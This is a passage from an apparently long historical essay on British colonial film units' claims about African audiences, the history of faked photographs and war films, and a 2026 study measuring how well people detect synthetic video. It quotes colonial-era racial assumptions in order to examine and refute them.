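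The Kenyan officer who thought his audiences had no feelings for others had been showing war films such as *Heroic Malta*. People laughed as rescuers treated the wounded, even after he carefully explained what they would see, and he was so upset that he cut some of the scenes. He compared their reaction to laughing at Charlie Chaplin slipping on a banana skin, then complained that Kenyans didn't appreciate scenery or flowers.

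Newell may be right that such laughter expressed contempt, but people may equally have been embarrassed, or amused by something in the acting. Contempt, like cruelty, is a motive inferred from the laughter, since nobody at these shows asked people why they laughed.

Government officers' complaints about villagers' cruelty look odd, because at about the same time the government was coaching villagers not to pity a sick man. It did this with *Machi Gaba* ("The Village that Crept Ahead"), Sellers's favourite among his own films, which shows a dirty village in northern Nigeria that cleans itself up and prospers. When a sick man appeared, the commentator asked the audience whether they were sorry for him, and they said they were. When he asked again later, the crowd was supposed to roar that they were not, "because he is a dirty man and lives in a dirty house".

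In Northern Rhodesia in 1943, an information officer put *Machi Gaba* at the top of his bill, and at every show people laughed helplessly. He guessed that they found "Mohammedan dress amusing" and were going home with the idea "that the Nigerians are funny people". He called it the least popular film so far, although he thought it would have succeeded as a travelogue. Newell points out that one could as easily call it a hit. It failed to teach audiences about rubbish, but they enjoyed it as a comedy about foreigners. The officer's guess about the clothes is plausible, and people could have laughed at them without misunderstanding the film.

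The best evidence about laughter comes from Nigeria in 1952, because Morton-Williams both listened to audiences and questioned them. In the Hausa-speaking village of Soba, the whole audience was "hilarious" at the death of the baby in *Amenu's Child*. In Dashit, a Berom village, the staff had to stop the film at this scene to restore order. These reactions would have appalled the officer in Kenya. But the people in Soba were laughing at the parents, who had taken a sick child to an obvious charlatan. They said "It's just what they deserved" and "If they haven't any sense, they must put up with it". They had to follow the story to judge the parents this harshly.

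Yoruba viewers in Egan and Ilaro called the mother in the film a fool. They also criticised the acting and found the cut to the dead child startling, as a London film critic might have. Morton-Williams considered laughter an appropriate reaction because he thought laughing at folly helped keep people in line. He was right not to conclude that the audience now preferred hospitals, since someone could think the healer in the film was a fraud and still trust another.

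Every Nigerian audience that saw *Smallpox* that year laughed, including Hausa viewers, who were generally quieter. They laughed when a traditional healer ran off into the bush with his patient as the vaccinators arrived, and again when the health team burst into an empty hut. The commentator's script called the patient foolish. Newell thinks they may have enjoyed seeing two villagers outwit officials, as small heroes do in folktales and in Chaplin's films, which were very popular. That explanation fits these scenes well, but some of these audiences also cheered when the patient left hospital cured, so they can't have been simply against the doctors.

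Sometimes the projection was at fault. Rice reports that staff at Awgu showed a film about the area's development at 16 frames a second, slower than it was shot, so everyone in it moved in slow motion. The audience laughed. People had thought hard about how they would appear to strangers, and they later complained at a council meeting that the film had shamed them by making them look lazier than others.

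The general claim that laughter meant cruelty or incomprehension is therefore wrong. Some of the laughter at wounded men in Kenya may still have been cruel, but there is no way to tell now.

### Films about strangers, and men who walked out

McLuhan concluded from Wilson's experiences that "the native of Ghana cannot accept a film about Nigerians", even after training, because he can't carry his experience from one film to the next. Morton-Williams had already come close to testing the reverse. His Nigerian audiences watched *Amenu's Child*, a film from the Gold Coast (now Ghana), and judged its characters as readily as if they had been neighbours. People in African towns had also been queuing for years to see American cowboy films, which showed a way of life few of them can have known first-hand.

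The weaker claim that unfamiliar content makes films harder to understand is quite likely true. Unfamiliar settings made shots harder to connect in the Turkish tests, and Morton-Williams thought audiences would understand behaviour on the screen only if they could find something like it in their own culture. Commentators dealt with this simply by not mentioning where a film came from.

Burns describes a film made to persuade farmers to dig contour ridges, long banks of earth that stop rain from washing soil downhill. Several men got up and left, and the film-maker concluded that their minds were too primitive to follow it. Burns thinks they understood exactly what the British wanted and didn't want to do that much digging. He can't have asked them either, but his explanation seems more likely, since people usually leave a show because they dislike it and these men had reason to dislike being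 told to do so much work.

Officials answering the 1943 questions also disagreed about what bored audiences did. The representative in the Gold Coast said that people shouted questions at the interpreter. The expert in Tanganyika replied that audiences there were "not sufficiently sophisticated to be bored". An official who assumed this could call people simple if they stayed and baffled if they left, so nothing an audience did could disprove his view.

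### Why officials went on believing it

Part of the answer is racial theory that predated the films. In 1917 A. S. Judd, who wrote about schooling in northern Nigeria, compared African and European sight. "Movement arrests his eye as it does not the eye of a European," he wrote of the African boy, and he thought that pictures of even familiar objects meant little to "the primitive pagan". So Sellers already had an explanation available when his audience noticed a moving chicken. But Judd also noticed that Muslim boys learned the Roman alphabet faster than others, and he attributed this to their having often seen Arabic writing, even if they couldn't read it. He could equally have explained difficulty with pictures by a lack of experience with them.

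The theory was also useful to filmmakers, because if Africans needed a special technique, the government needed a unit that had mastered it. Films for the Colonies' *Film Rules* describes Sellers as trying to define a distinctly "colonial" cinema, with theories that relied on racial assumptions and reinforced them. Sellers benefited from the theory, so he had little reason to look for evidence against it. He may still have been sincere, and he gave his spare time to film long before it was his job.

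The Unit also discounted the views of Africans, whether they were educated or not. When someone suggested in 1942 that it employ one or two Africans, Sellers objected that anyone with the right qualifications would be "too out of touch" with illiterate villagers. The Unit settled on one part-time adviser, Fela Sowande, and publicised his appointment at every opportunity. In 1945 its magazine dismissed the opinions of most people in Nigerian audiences because they were "not sufficiently qualified".

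Burns gives most weight to politics. In southern Africa, where white minorities meant to keep power, he says it was "a short step" from doubting that Africans could understand films to deciding that they couldn't take part in a modern democracy. This helps explain why the belief lasted so long. As late as 1986 the South African director Rudi Meyer warned that if a film shows a man going into a house, black African viewers need to see him come out. His warning resembles Wilson's story about the man who walked off the screen, but by Meyer's time millions of black South Africans had grown up with films.

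At the same time, colonial governments censored commercial films because they were afraid of what the films might do to African viewers. Southern Rhodesia didn't let Africans see the film of the 1910 boxing match in which the black champion Jack Johnson beat Jim Jeffries, who was white. The censors must have expected Africans to understand it. An official could fear the influence of films and also believe that Africans couldn't follow them without quite contradicting himself, if he was thinking of townspeople in one case and villagers in the other, or if he supposed that an exciting image affects even people who miss the plot. But those who spoke of "the African" as a single kind of viewer couldn't reconcile the two beliefs this way.

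The townspeople hardly appear in the Unit's reports. Burns's *The birth of the Bioscope* describes cinemas in the growing cities where Africans gathered in large numbers, "relatively free from colonial observation", to watch westerns and later martial arts films and Bollywood musicals. Officials mostly wrote about their own shows, where they would find the least experienced viewers, so even accurate reports would have given a badly skewed picture of the African audience.

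The setting distorted it further. Brian Larkin, who has written a book about media in Nigeria, sees government film shows primarily as political events, much as Rice does. Chiefs stood in the projector beam and endorsed the message as giant silhouettes. In the Gold Coast in 1943, staff fitted a lamp to the screen to light up troublemakers for everyone to see. In Kenya, according to the historian Charles Ambler, crews used their tours to collect intelligence, and in 1947 the nationalist Paul Ngei took the microphone at a show to advertise a political meeting.

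People being watched by their chief and their government have reasons to clap, keep quiet or shout "yes" that have nothing to do with film. As Newell says, Larkin's account explains the organisers better than the crowd, who also came to gossip, sell food and stay up late. This is another reason not to treat the crowd's noise as a test of whether they understood the film.

### In the officials' defence

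Dismissing the whole enterprise as propaganda and pseudoscience would be unfair to some of the people in it. Hookworm and malaria were real problems, and a film about latrines could do some good. Burns calls the British motives part altruistic and part capitalistic, because healthier peasants who farmed better also brought in more revenue. Rice thinks scholars have focused too much on Sellers's rules and missed the more progressive side of the Unit's work. By the end of the 1940s, for example, the Unit was running extensive training schools for local film-makers.

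Some staff also doubted the rules, or at least their own judgment. Spurr wrote of his methods in 1948 that "there is the unhappy possibility that we may be wrong". In 1950 K. W. Blackburne, the Colonial Office's director of information services, said it was a mistake to judge films by the size of the crowd, or to ask Europeans and educated Africans whether the films suited villagers. He wanted the reactions of people "who are not accustomed to films". That evidence was missing, and Morton-Williams's fieldwork followed within two years.

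In the same year, G. B. Odunton's *One Step Ahead*, published in the Unit's own magazine, questioned the special technique. Odunton worked for the new Gold Coast unit and thought that "it is better to lead one step ahead than to trail behind". He admitted that he didn't yet know how illiterate audiences would take his unit's films, because it hadn't shown them any. One of those films, *Amenu's Child*, had a mixed reception in Nigeria two years later, which gave neither side of the argument much support.

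Spurr also deserves credit for attributing the difference between audiences to experience. He wrote that Europeans and educated Africans brought "their own experience of film going" to a film, so they couldn't see the need for a slower tempo. "Time will close this gap," he predicted, and soonest in places where people saw films regularly. His view that the villagers were at the stage film-making had reached in 1910 is condescending, but he expected practice to remove the difference, which it couldn't do if the cause were a defect in the African eye. The comparison with more experienced neighbours in Turkey suggests that he was right.

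The Unit's neglect of its African commentators also had one good result. They travelled without European supervision and adapted the films as they saw fit. A village schoolmaster who was supposed to translate the script of *Mixed Farming* described what he saw on the screen instead. Arthur Champion, who worked with films in Kenya, admitted that the Africans' jokes "went down better than ours". The rules were based on the idea that viewers were helpless, but the shows depended on commentators who knew otherwise.

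### Did officials just think that others are easier to sway?

Some of this has a less damning explanation. In 1983 the American sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect, the tendency to think that media influence other people more than oneself. In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Japanese planes dropped leaflets on a unit of black American soldiers with white officers on Iwo Jima, telling the soldiers that this was a white man's war. The unit was withdrawn the next day. Davison had heard of no sign that the leaflets affected the soldiers, but they seemed to have strongly affected the officers.

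Colonial film censorship looks very similar. Officials watched boxing films and westerns without fearing for their own conduct, but kept them from Africans because of what Africans might do. The effect may also have raised officials' hopes for film, since officials who think other people are easily swayed will expect a ten-minute film to change how those people feed their children.

But the effect doesn't fit the claims in the table very well, because it is about influence and most of those claims are about understanding. Officials complained that viewers missed the point, laughed at it or went home, which is almost the opposite of being swayed too easily. Later researchers also found that the effect shrinks or even reverses with messages that people think it wise to follow, such as health advice.

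The third-person effect also doesn't account for race. People make this mistake about their neighbours and fellow students, though usually more about groups that seem distant from them. By itself, the effect would have led officials to worry about English factory workers as well, as many of their class did, but it can't explain why they wrote about "the African" eye. A full test would need officials' estimates of how much films swayed both themselves and their audiences, and nobody seems to have asked them. The effect accounts for at most some of the censorship and some of the optimism.

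### Why there is no percentage

Five of the eight claims, or 63 per cent, were contradicted or unsupported. That percentage depends on which claims were chosen and how they were grouped, so it doesn't measure how much of the naive audience officials made up. Giving pans and cuts separate rows would raise it to 67 per cent, and merging the row on cuts with the one on linking scenes would raise it to 71.

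A more serious problem is that observation and prejudice are often mixed in a single sentence. When Sellers wrote that illiterate Africans couldn't link scenes together, he was partly right about what his viewers did, wrong about why, and far too sweeping about whom it applied to. We can't sensibly put a fraction on how much of that claim was prejudice. A prejudiced observer can also be right about particular things, such as the magnified mosquitoes. Nor does a wrong claim have to come from prejudice. Wilson's theory about focusing in front of the screen was bad optics, and he applied it to anyone who wasn't used to films.

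Calculating a percentage would also require a count of all the shows, and the archive holds only those that someone thought worth describing. An official who expected bewilderment had something to report when he saw it, but he may not have written anything down if a village watched a film about latrines and understood it.

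## How people learned that photographs and films could be faked

William Mumler's customers in the 1860s could see perfectly well what his photographs showed. Each was a portrait of a living person with a pale figure behind, and the customer had to decide whether the figure was a dead relative or a trick. Viewers of synthetic video face much the same problem, which makes this history a closer parallel than anyone's first encounter with film. (Philosophers have used it too, in arguing about deepfakes.)

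Experts may know how to make a fake decades before newspapers and their readers commonly know that such fakes exist. Courts and other institutions may take even longer to adopt rules for dealing with them.

Trust in the camera was high when Mumler began. In 1860 a writer in London's *Art-Journal* declared that the photograph "cannot deceive". A year later Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that nobody could tamper with a stereograph, a pair of photographs that looks solid through a viewer, because any alteration would stand out. Carter (2010) quotes both in *Ocular Proof*, a history of photographs in court. Yet the London Stereoscopic Company was already selling photographs of staged ghosts, which buyers knew were a joke. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *The Ghost in the Stereoscope* dates one of them to about 1856. Directions for making ghosts spread from the same year, according to Popular Science's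 *Victorian ghost photographs amused viewers with spooky thrills*. A photographer could expose a plate twice or slip a transparent figure into the camera.

### A hearing over ghosts

Mumler, a Boston engraver, made his first spirit photograph public in November 1862 in the *Banner of Light*, a spiritualist newspaper. Guinness World Records' *First "Spirit Photograph"* describes it as a self-portrait with the faint outline of a woman, whom he identified as his cousin, who had died about twelve years earlier. The American Philosophical Society notes that he was soon charging ten dollars a picture, when the average portrait cost pennies.

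Some people detected the spirit photographer William Mumler's fakery within months. In February 1863 a doctor recognised the spirit in his own portrait as a living person, who was a man according to Getty's *The Man Who Photographed Ghosts* and the doctor's wife according to Artnet News. In 1865 the showman P. T. Barnum explained the trick to general readers in *Spiritual photographing*, a chapter of his book on humbugs.

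Mumler carried on and moved to New York, where in 1869 he charged P. V. Hickey of the *World* newspaper ten dollars for a sitting. Hickey complained to the mayor, who referred the matter to Joseph Tooker, a city marshal. Tooker then had his own picture taken. When Hickey returned for a second sitting, the ghost beside him in the photograph had Tooker's face, according to Shades of the Departed (2008), a blog about old photographs.

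The preliminary hearing lasted seven days. Kate Scott writes on Oxford University Press's blog that photographers described nine ways of imitating a spirit, and that one photographer, Abraham Bogardus, submitted a picture he had made of Barnum with the ghost of Abraham Lincoln. Hull's *New York Correspondence*, a photographer's report on the case from that year, explains a method devised by Oscar Mason. Mason copied a figure on to a sliver of mica, fixed it to a stick with a pin, and placed it inside the camera so that its image fell on the plate with the sitter's. Between them, Mason and Bogardus fooled Barnum and at least half a dozen others, who knew a trick was coming and had watched the whole process, from cleaning the glass to developing the negative.

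The judge let Mumler go because the prosecution had not proved how he made his pictures, though Hull reports that the judge was "morally convinced that trickery and fraud were used". Hull blamed the judge's own earlier refusal to let anyone seize the apparatus. Without it, the experts could describe nine ways to fake such pictures but could not say which one Mumler had used. It was much harder to prove that a particular picture was fake than to prove that someone could have faked it.

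Hull also found flaws in the pictures. In one, the shadow on a ghostly woman's face fell on the opposite side from the shadow on the sitter's, and her arm hung too low for her hand to reach around him, as it was supposed to. Mumler's side replied that spirits supply their own light. Hull answered that a lamp flame has no dark side. This was a good point, but people who wanted to believe in the picture could still reject it.

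Most spiritualists came from moneyed backgrounds, according to Literary Hub's *The Man Who Dared Photograph the Dead*, and a prominent former judge testified for Mumler. Yet the New York *Herald* complained that the decision left Mumler free "to inveigle all the countrymen he can into his gallery". This stereotype of the gullible countryman is no more convincing than the simpleton in Robert Paul's film thirty years later. Many customers were presumably grieving, since the Civil War had just killed more than three-quarters of a million people. Hull says one man did not recognise his wife in the picture until a well-known believer told him it looked like her, and then he swore to the likeness.

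By then the wider public certainly knew about such fakes. *Harper's Weekly* put the hearing on its cover, and its back page had a cartoon in which a Mr Dobbs sits for Mumler to please his fiancée and gets a portrait with his five dead wives. Michael Leja, an art historian quoted in National Geographic's *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'*, credits Mumler with a key part in making people consider the possibility of fraud when they thought about photography. Some photographers later argued that the trial had hurt their trade more than Mumler would have if left alone. They feared that people would become more inclined to doubt all portraits, including honest ones, a tendency psychologists would now call a response bias. There seem to be no sales figures to show whether this happened.

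The photographers' section of the American Institute passed a non-binding resolution on 4 May 1869 condemning such methods. Demand for spirit photographs continued despite the public exposure. Mumler went back to making them, though he never recovered from the $3,000 cost of his defence, according to the American Museum of Photography's *William Mumler*. Others took up the business in France and Britain.

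### Why courts wanted a witness

A few months before the hearing, an American law journal printed *The Legal Relations of Photographs* (1869), signed "J.A.J." It argued that photographs were so truthful that courts should treat them as original evidence, free of the mistakes and lapses of memory that affect eyewitnesses.

Judges had some reason to view photographs favorably. In the earliest American precedent for using photographs as evidence, *Luco v. United States* (1859), the Supreme Court used photographs of seals and signatures to conclude that a land grant was forged.

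Most early doubts came up when somebody stood to lose money. In a dispute over a Massachusetts will in the 1860s, with more than two million dollars at stake, both sides brought in photographers, who contradicted each other. One lawyer dismissed the pictures as "hearsay of the sun". In 1871 a New York judge said that before relying on a photograph, a court would have to know about the lens, the angle, the sensitivity of the plate, the focus and the photographer's skill. But in 1882 a Georgia judge still could not imagine "a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun", in an opinion that the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin quotes in *Photographs furnish evidence*.

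Courts settled on treating a photograph like a map or a diagram. In *Cowley v. People* (1881), New York's highest court held that jurors could see a photograph if other testimony showed it to be a correct likeness, and that it remained open to doubt like any other proof. John Henry Wigmore, whose treatise on evidence first appeared in 1904, wrote that a photograph is "somebody's testimony, – or it is nothing".

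Suppose a woman sues over a fall on a broken step, and her lawyer wants to show the jury a photograph of the step. He calls a neighbour, who swears that the step looked like that on the day. Mnookin points out in *Photographic Evidence* that the neighbour need not have taken the photograph, as long as she is familiar with what it shows. The other side can then ask her how she knows, and the jury decides how far to trust the photograph partly by deciding how far to trust her.

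Carter dates this standard to the 1880s in the United States, 20 to 30 years after *Luco*, and to the mid-1890s in Britain. Canadian courts first ruled on the point in 1936.

Judges didn't need 20 years to learn that photographs could mislead, since the New York judge gave a good list of reasons in 1871. Appeal courts make a rule only when someone objects, and lawyers didn't challenge the earliest photographs. The rule was also an old one. According to Carter's summary, Mnookin argues that comparing photographs to maps gave the new medium a familiar precedent and protected the tradition of spoken testimony. Carter puts more weight on growing awareness of manipulation, and cites an 1886 article, *The Photograph as a False Witness*, which warned that "the liar may use the sun as a tool". Mnookin's explanation fits the dates better, because *Cowley* came five years before that article, but courts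 had heard testimony about doctored photographs in the 1870s, which may also have contributed to the rule.

The rule is no good at detecting fakes. Many of Mumler's customers would have sincerely sworn that the ghost was their mother. But it gives lawyers a person to question about each picture, and that person risks a perjury charge for lying. This works in a courtroom because somebody there is paid to be suspicious, while newspaper readers and cinema audiences had nobody doing this for them.

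### Battles in New Jersey and Blackburn

The first film-makers to cover wars had little to film and even less permission to film it, because armies had begun to rely on concealment and officials were tightening their control of reporting. *Filming, faking and propaganda* (Bottomore, 2007) describes how film companies coped between 1897 and about 1902, partly by inventing the "acted fake". The correspondent Frederic Villiers, who went to the Greco-Turkish War of 1897, complained of "a very cold-blooded, uninspiring way of fighting". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Early History of Faking War on Film*, he slipped through the Turkish lines and asked an Ottoman governor when and where the next fight would be.

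In the Spanish-American War of 1898, Edison's cameraman William Paley filmed the wreck of the battleship *Maine* and troops landing in Cuba, but he caught a fever and returned to Florida before the fighting began. Edison's company added re-enactments to liven up his footage. One eleven-second re-enactment shows Spanish soldiers marching Cuban rebels to a wall and shooting them. Movies Silently's *Shooting Captured Insurgents (1898) A Silent Film Review* (2021) gives New Jersey as the likely location. Military History Now's *The First Picture Show* (2019) describes another film that supposedly shows American troops in action but actually shows National Guardsmen fighting a mock battle in New Jersey after the war ended.

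British companies also staged scenes of the Boer War, which began in 1899. Norden Films staged its scenes in the countryside outside Blackburn, in Lancashire, according to Luminous-Lint, a website on the history of photography. Joe Rosenthal went to South Africa, but he staged a skirmish there with cavalry who agreed to take part.

It is hard to say whether audiences believed these films. Military History Now says the execution film "likely outraged" people, but it quotes nobody who was outraged. The British Film Institute (BFI) has better evidence from the Poly Concerts, a series of shows with many Boer War films on the bill. Audiences there cheered, booed and sneered at the films regardless of how the film-maker had got the footage. The BFI concludes that patriotism excited them, not authenticity. That seems right, but the booing doesn't show whether they thought the films were real, because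 people boo actors playing villains as well as real politicians in newsreels.

The makers obviously knew from the start that photographs and films could be faked, but it is much less clear when the public commonly knew. By 1904 a world's fair in St Louis was staging Boer War scenes as live entertainment, and the stereoscopic photographs of them show far more action than real war photographs do. Visitors must have understood that people could restage a battle, but they wouldn't necessarily have concluded that the battle they had seen on film in 1900 had been staged too.

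Unlike the courts, cinemas never had a settled rule on faked footage. The fake newsreels of 1934 would have broken a rule requiring a notice on staged scenes.

### The fairies at Cottingley

In 1917, in the Yorkshire village of Cottingley, Elsie Wright, aged 16, and her cousin Frances Griffiths, aged nine, borrowed a camera from Elsie's father and took photographs that appeared to show them with fairies. Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, published the pictures in the *Strand Magazine* in December 1920, followed by a second article in March 1921 and a book in 1922.

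Conan Doyle asked experts to examine the girls' fairy photographs before he vouched for them. According to The Public Domain Review's *Sir Arthur and the Fairies*, they found no sign of doctoring in the prints but insisted that someone who knew enough about photography could have faked them. Conan Doyle told his readers that experts had checked the photographs and that they were not a hoax. He dismissed the experts' warning because the girls came from the artisan class, so "such tricks would be entirely beyond them". He assumed the photographers were simple, as colonial officials tended to assume viewers were, and the mistake did him more harm than it did the officials.

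The photographs had not been doctored, so the experts could not have found any sign of it. Elsie had copied published illustrations, and the girls had photographed the drawings outdoors. The camera accurately recorded what was in front of it, as Edison's did in New Jersey.

The truth came out gradually. In 1966 Elsie told a journalist that the fairies were "figments of my imagination" which she had somehow photographed. In 1978 the sceptic James Randi reported that computer enhancement had revealed strings holding them up, according to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Cottingley Fairies*. Geoffrey Crawley, editor of the *British Journal of Photography*, then wrote a series of articles on the affair, and on 17 February 1983 Elsie sent him a nine-page letter explaining how she and her cousin Frances had done it. By then Conan Doyle and his collaborator Gardner were long dead (Ferguson, 2025). Elsie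 said all five photographs were fakes, but Frances maintained until her death in 1986 that the fifth was genuine, as Betsy Golden Kellem recounts in an article for the History channel.

Two people kept the secret for 62 years, from publication to the letter in 1983, but that doesn't mean Britain believed in the fairies all that time. The articles caused a furore in which, Ferguson writes, people lost jobs and reputations suffered, so many people evidently doubted the story from the start, though nobody counted the doubters or the believers.

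### "Nothing but the Truth"

The *New York Evening Graphic*, a tabloid of the 1920s, printed photographs of events that no camera had recorded. Its staff posed models in the scene, then pasted on the heads of the real people. The pictures showed executions, wild parties, bedroom scandals and, after the film star Rudolph Valentino died in 1926, his arrival in heaven. The editors called these pictures "composographs" and claimed that putting the word in the caption kept them true to the paper's motto, "Nothing but the Truth".

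According to American Heritage, Mathew Brady had already made a composite picture of a meeting of Lincoln's cabinet. The *Graphic* added the label, a forerunner of the ones platforms now put on synthetic video. The label did no visible harm to sales, and these pictures helped make the *Graphic* the second-largest evening paper in the city.

Presumably no reader mistook the picture of Valentino in heaven for a real photograph, but the bedroom scenes may have misled some people. Someone glancing at a newsstand would see a photograph of a well-known man in an embarrassing position, and might not read the caption or know what a composograph was. Even a reader who did know might come away with a vivid but wrong idea of what had happened. Without a survey of readers, the editors' defence can't be tested. It was also convenient for them, because they could sell the picture as a photograph and still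 respond to complaints as if it were a drawing.

### The predicted end of belief

In 1992, two years after the release of Photoshop, William J. Mitchell, a scholar of architecture and computing, published *The Reconfigured Eye*. In its third chapter, *Intention and Artifice*, Mitchell (1994) argues that people trusted photographs because light from the scene formed the image automatically, leaving the photographer little chance to interfere. By contrast, anyone could alter a digital image at any point, and the file, unlike a negative, held no physical trace of the change. He wrote that the referent, the thing in the picture, "has come unstuck" and that images were "no longer guaranteed as visual truth". In a later chapter, *How to Do Things with Pictures*, he describes digital images as "relentlessly destabilizing the old photographic orthodoxy".

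Mitchell opened with an incident from January 1989, when American fighters shot down two Libyan planes. The United States showed the United Nations blurred photographs of what it said were missiles on one of them. Libya's ambassador called the pictures "completely fake", a year before Photoshop was released. If they were genuine, he was seeking the benefit of dismissing real images as fake, which people now call the liar's dividend. It isn't clear that he gained anything from the claim.

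Some theorists went further than Mitchell and announced the death of photography, and a few legal scholars wanted courts to exclude digital photographs unless someone could prove beyond dispute that they were accurate.

A committee of the British House of Lords took up the question in late 1997 and concluded early the next year that digital images were safe to use as evidence, The Independent reported. Its members worried that people would believe fakes too readily, which was almost the opposite of the theorists' worry. Introducing the House of Lords (1998) debate on the report, Lord Craig of Radley warned that people's usual scepticism might be "suspended when confronted with a very believable picture", though the picture could be a fake that nobody could detect without a record of its handling. Lord Brain, who knew a good deal about photography, added that people could manipulate images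 just as well forty years earlier, but the work took longer and they left a record by writing down each step.

Carter found that by 2010 no significant case in Britain, Canada or the United States had challenged the admission of digital photographs as evidence. Lawyers still introduced photographs through a witness, as they had since the 1880s. Outside the courts, he wrote, the predicted death of photography had not happened, and people still relied on photographs as they always had.

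The drastic version of the prediction was therefore wrong, at least for the first twenty years. It is harder to tell whether people came to trust photographs less, because Carter's evidence is about how people used them. A passport office, for example, may still require a photograph because it has no better way to identify people. Neither Mitchell nor Carter cites a survey that asked the public the same question about trust in, say, 1990 and 2005, which is the kind of evidence needed to show a decline.

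In fairness, Mitchell was mostly writing about what people had grounds to believe, and he thought the camera's credibility extraordinarily tenacious. His comparison with currency fits what followed rather well, since people kept accepting banknotes after governments left the gold standard. Photographs probably stayed credible partly because software let everyone make fakes but gave most people no motive to do it, so the share of fakes among the pictures a person saw may have stayed low. Nobody seems to have measured that share either. Geoffrey Batchen, one of the theorists Carter quotes from the 1990s, returned to the subject in The Brooklyn Rail's *Picture Kill* (2024), where photographic truth is once again "mortally threatened by new technologies".

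### How long each step took

| Fake, and when it appeared | Experts knew a method | Press and public commonly knew | An institution had a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit photographs, 1862 | Six years earlier | Within seven years | About 20 years later, in American courts |
| Staged films of the 1898 war | At once, having made them | No reliable date | None in cinemas 36 years later |
| Cottingley fairies, published 1920 | At once in general, after 62 years for the actual trick | Decades earlier, for faked photographs in general | None |
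| Composite news photographs, 1920s | Decades earlier | At once, if they read the caption | At once, but only the paper's own |
| Digital retouching on desktop computers, 1990 | From the start | Patchily in 1998, by the Lords committee's account | A century earlier, in American courts |

Some experts always knew how to make each kind of fake before it became famous, usually because people had already made one for fun or money. The column on public knowledge matters most for synthetic video, but its evidence is the weakest. Only the spirit photographs allow even a rough estimate of how long the public took to learn, and that estimate of seven years is an upper limit, because newspaper readers may well have known by 1863.

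Rules for judging whether a picture was genuine came late or not at all, and the one that lasted was borrowed from the rule for maps. It required someone to vouch for the picture and did not depend on detecting fakes, so it survived the arrival of digital photographs. In individual cases, too, people learned the truth from information about where a picture came from. They recognized a supposed ghost as a living man, read a caption, heard a confession, or learned where a cameraman had been in 1898. Hull looked for evidence in the pictures themselves, and his careful work on shadows and elbows persuaded people who already agreed with him.

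These four cases are a very small sample, and they are on record because somebody exposed them. More successful fakes would have taken longer to uncover or would still pass as genuine, so the intervals in the table probably understate how long fakes in general go undetected. Pictures of ghosts and fairies also attract more sceptics than a picture of a cavalry skirmish does. Historians are still unsure about some of the films of 1898, which suggests that there are others nobody has thought to question. A fairer test would start from one film company's complete production records, which show how it made each item, and count how many of the staged ones contemporaries had identified. Cases where people wrongly dismissed genuine photographs are even harder to trace, since a reader who did so in 1870 had no reason to write to anyone about it.

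In almost all these cases, nobody measured belief. The sources record fees, circulation, cheering and a few sworn statements by bereaved people. They don't show what share of viewers took a fake for real, or whether those who learned to doubt became better at telling real pictures from fake ones (discernment) or only more suspicious of all pictures. Even the best-documented hoax was nearly left unproven. If both cousins had died in 1980, the Cottingley file would contain only five photographs in which experts had found no doctoring, a remark about figments of the imagination, and Randi's claim that strings were visible.

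## How well people now tell synthetic video from real video

Researchers who test people on synthetic video know which clips are fake, an advantage that historians of Mumler's ghost photographs lack. They can count how often people miss a fake and how often they doubt a real clip, which lets them separate skill at spotting fakes from a general tendency to doubt video.

### Measuring discernment and bias

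Suppose a viewer watches a set of clips and calls each one real or fake. Her hit rate is the share of fake clips she calls fake, and her false-alarm rate is the share of real clips she calls fake. The hit rate means little alone, since someone who calls every clip fake would have a hit rate of 100%.

Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of discernment, d′ ("d prime"), and a measure of response bias called the criterion, c:

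d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. A viewer with 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A viewer with a d′ of 0 calls real clips fake as often as she calls fakes fake. A positive c means that a viewer leans towards answering "real", and a negative c means that she leans towards "fake".

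The formulas are based on a model in which each clip looks more or less fake to the viewer, and she says "fake" when that impression passes some threshold. Fakes look faker on average than real clips, but some real clips look faker than some fakes. The measure d′ is the distance between the two averages, and c is the distance from their midpoint to her threshold.

### The DF26 test

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested people on clips of one person speaking, as in a video blog, a press briefing or a studio interview. They had 271 real clips and made 2,420 fake ones with seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged 30 clips per session, ten from DF26 and the rest from two slightly older collections of deepfakes. Half of the 30 were fake, but the volunteers weren't told the proportion. The volunteers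 completed 232 sessions. The researchers didn't record participants' identities, but estimate that about 118 people took part.

The volunteers identified 52.6 per cent of the DF26 fakes and 76.0 per cent of the real clips correctly, so they mistook 24.0 per cent of the real clips for fakes (the false-alarm rate). The z values for the hit and false-alarm rates are about 0.07 and −0.71. This gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.77 and a response bias (c) of about 0.32, which means the volunteers leaned towards answering "real".

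The paper's subtitle is "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", and it describes 52.6 per cent as near chance. That is too gloomy. A viewer with no discernment who called 24 per cent of real clips fake would also call 24 per cent of the fakes fake, and these viewers caught more than twice that share. They were right about 64 per cent of the time overall, which is poor but clearly better than tossing a coin. (The paper's counts for each generator add up to 51.1 per cent, not 52.6, but the difference hardly changes d′.)

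Viewers could not tell real recordings from the clips that LTX 2.3, an open model from Lightricks, had made by continuing the first frame of a real video. They identified only 25.2 per cent of these clips as synthetic, almost exactly the rate at which they mistook real footage for synthetic. But they caught about three-quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6. An average over generators therefore depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

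### Why older fakes were easier

The same people caught 74.5 per cent of the fakes in one older collection, Celeb-DF++, and 69.8 per cent in the other, DeepSpeak v2, with a d′ of about 1.35 and 1.13 respectively. Most of those fakes swap a face, move its lips or animate a portrait, so the visual errors are concentrated around the face, and the rest of the footage is often real. Recent generators make the whole scene at once, so there is no seam between a fake face and a real background.

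The viewers were probably not less careful with the new clips. Clips from all three collections came in random order, and people wrongly doubted real ones at nearly the same rate in each, between 24 and 27 per cent. Their threshold for calling a clip fake stayed the same while the fakes changed. This also explains why c, the measure of bias, was close to zero on the older collections (0.02 and 0.04) but 0.32 on DF26, where a higher value means more trusting. The measure starts from the halfway point between real and fake. When fakes look more like recordings, that point moves towards the real clips, so a viewer whose threshold hasn't moved ends up on the trusting side of it.

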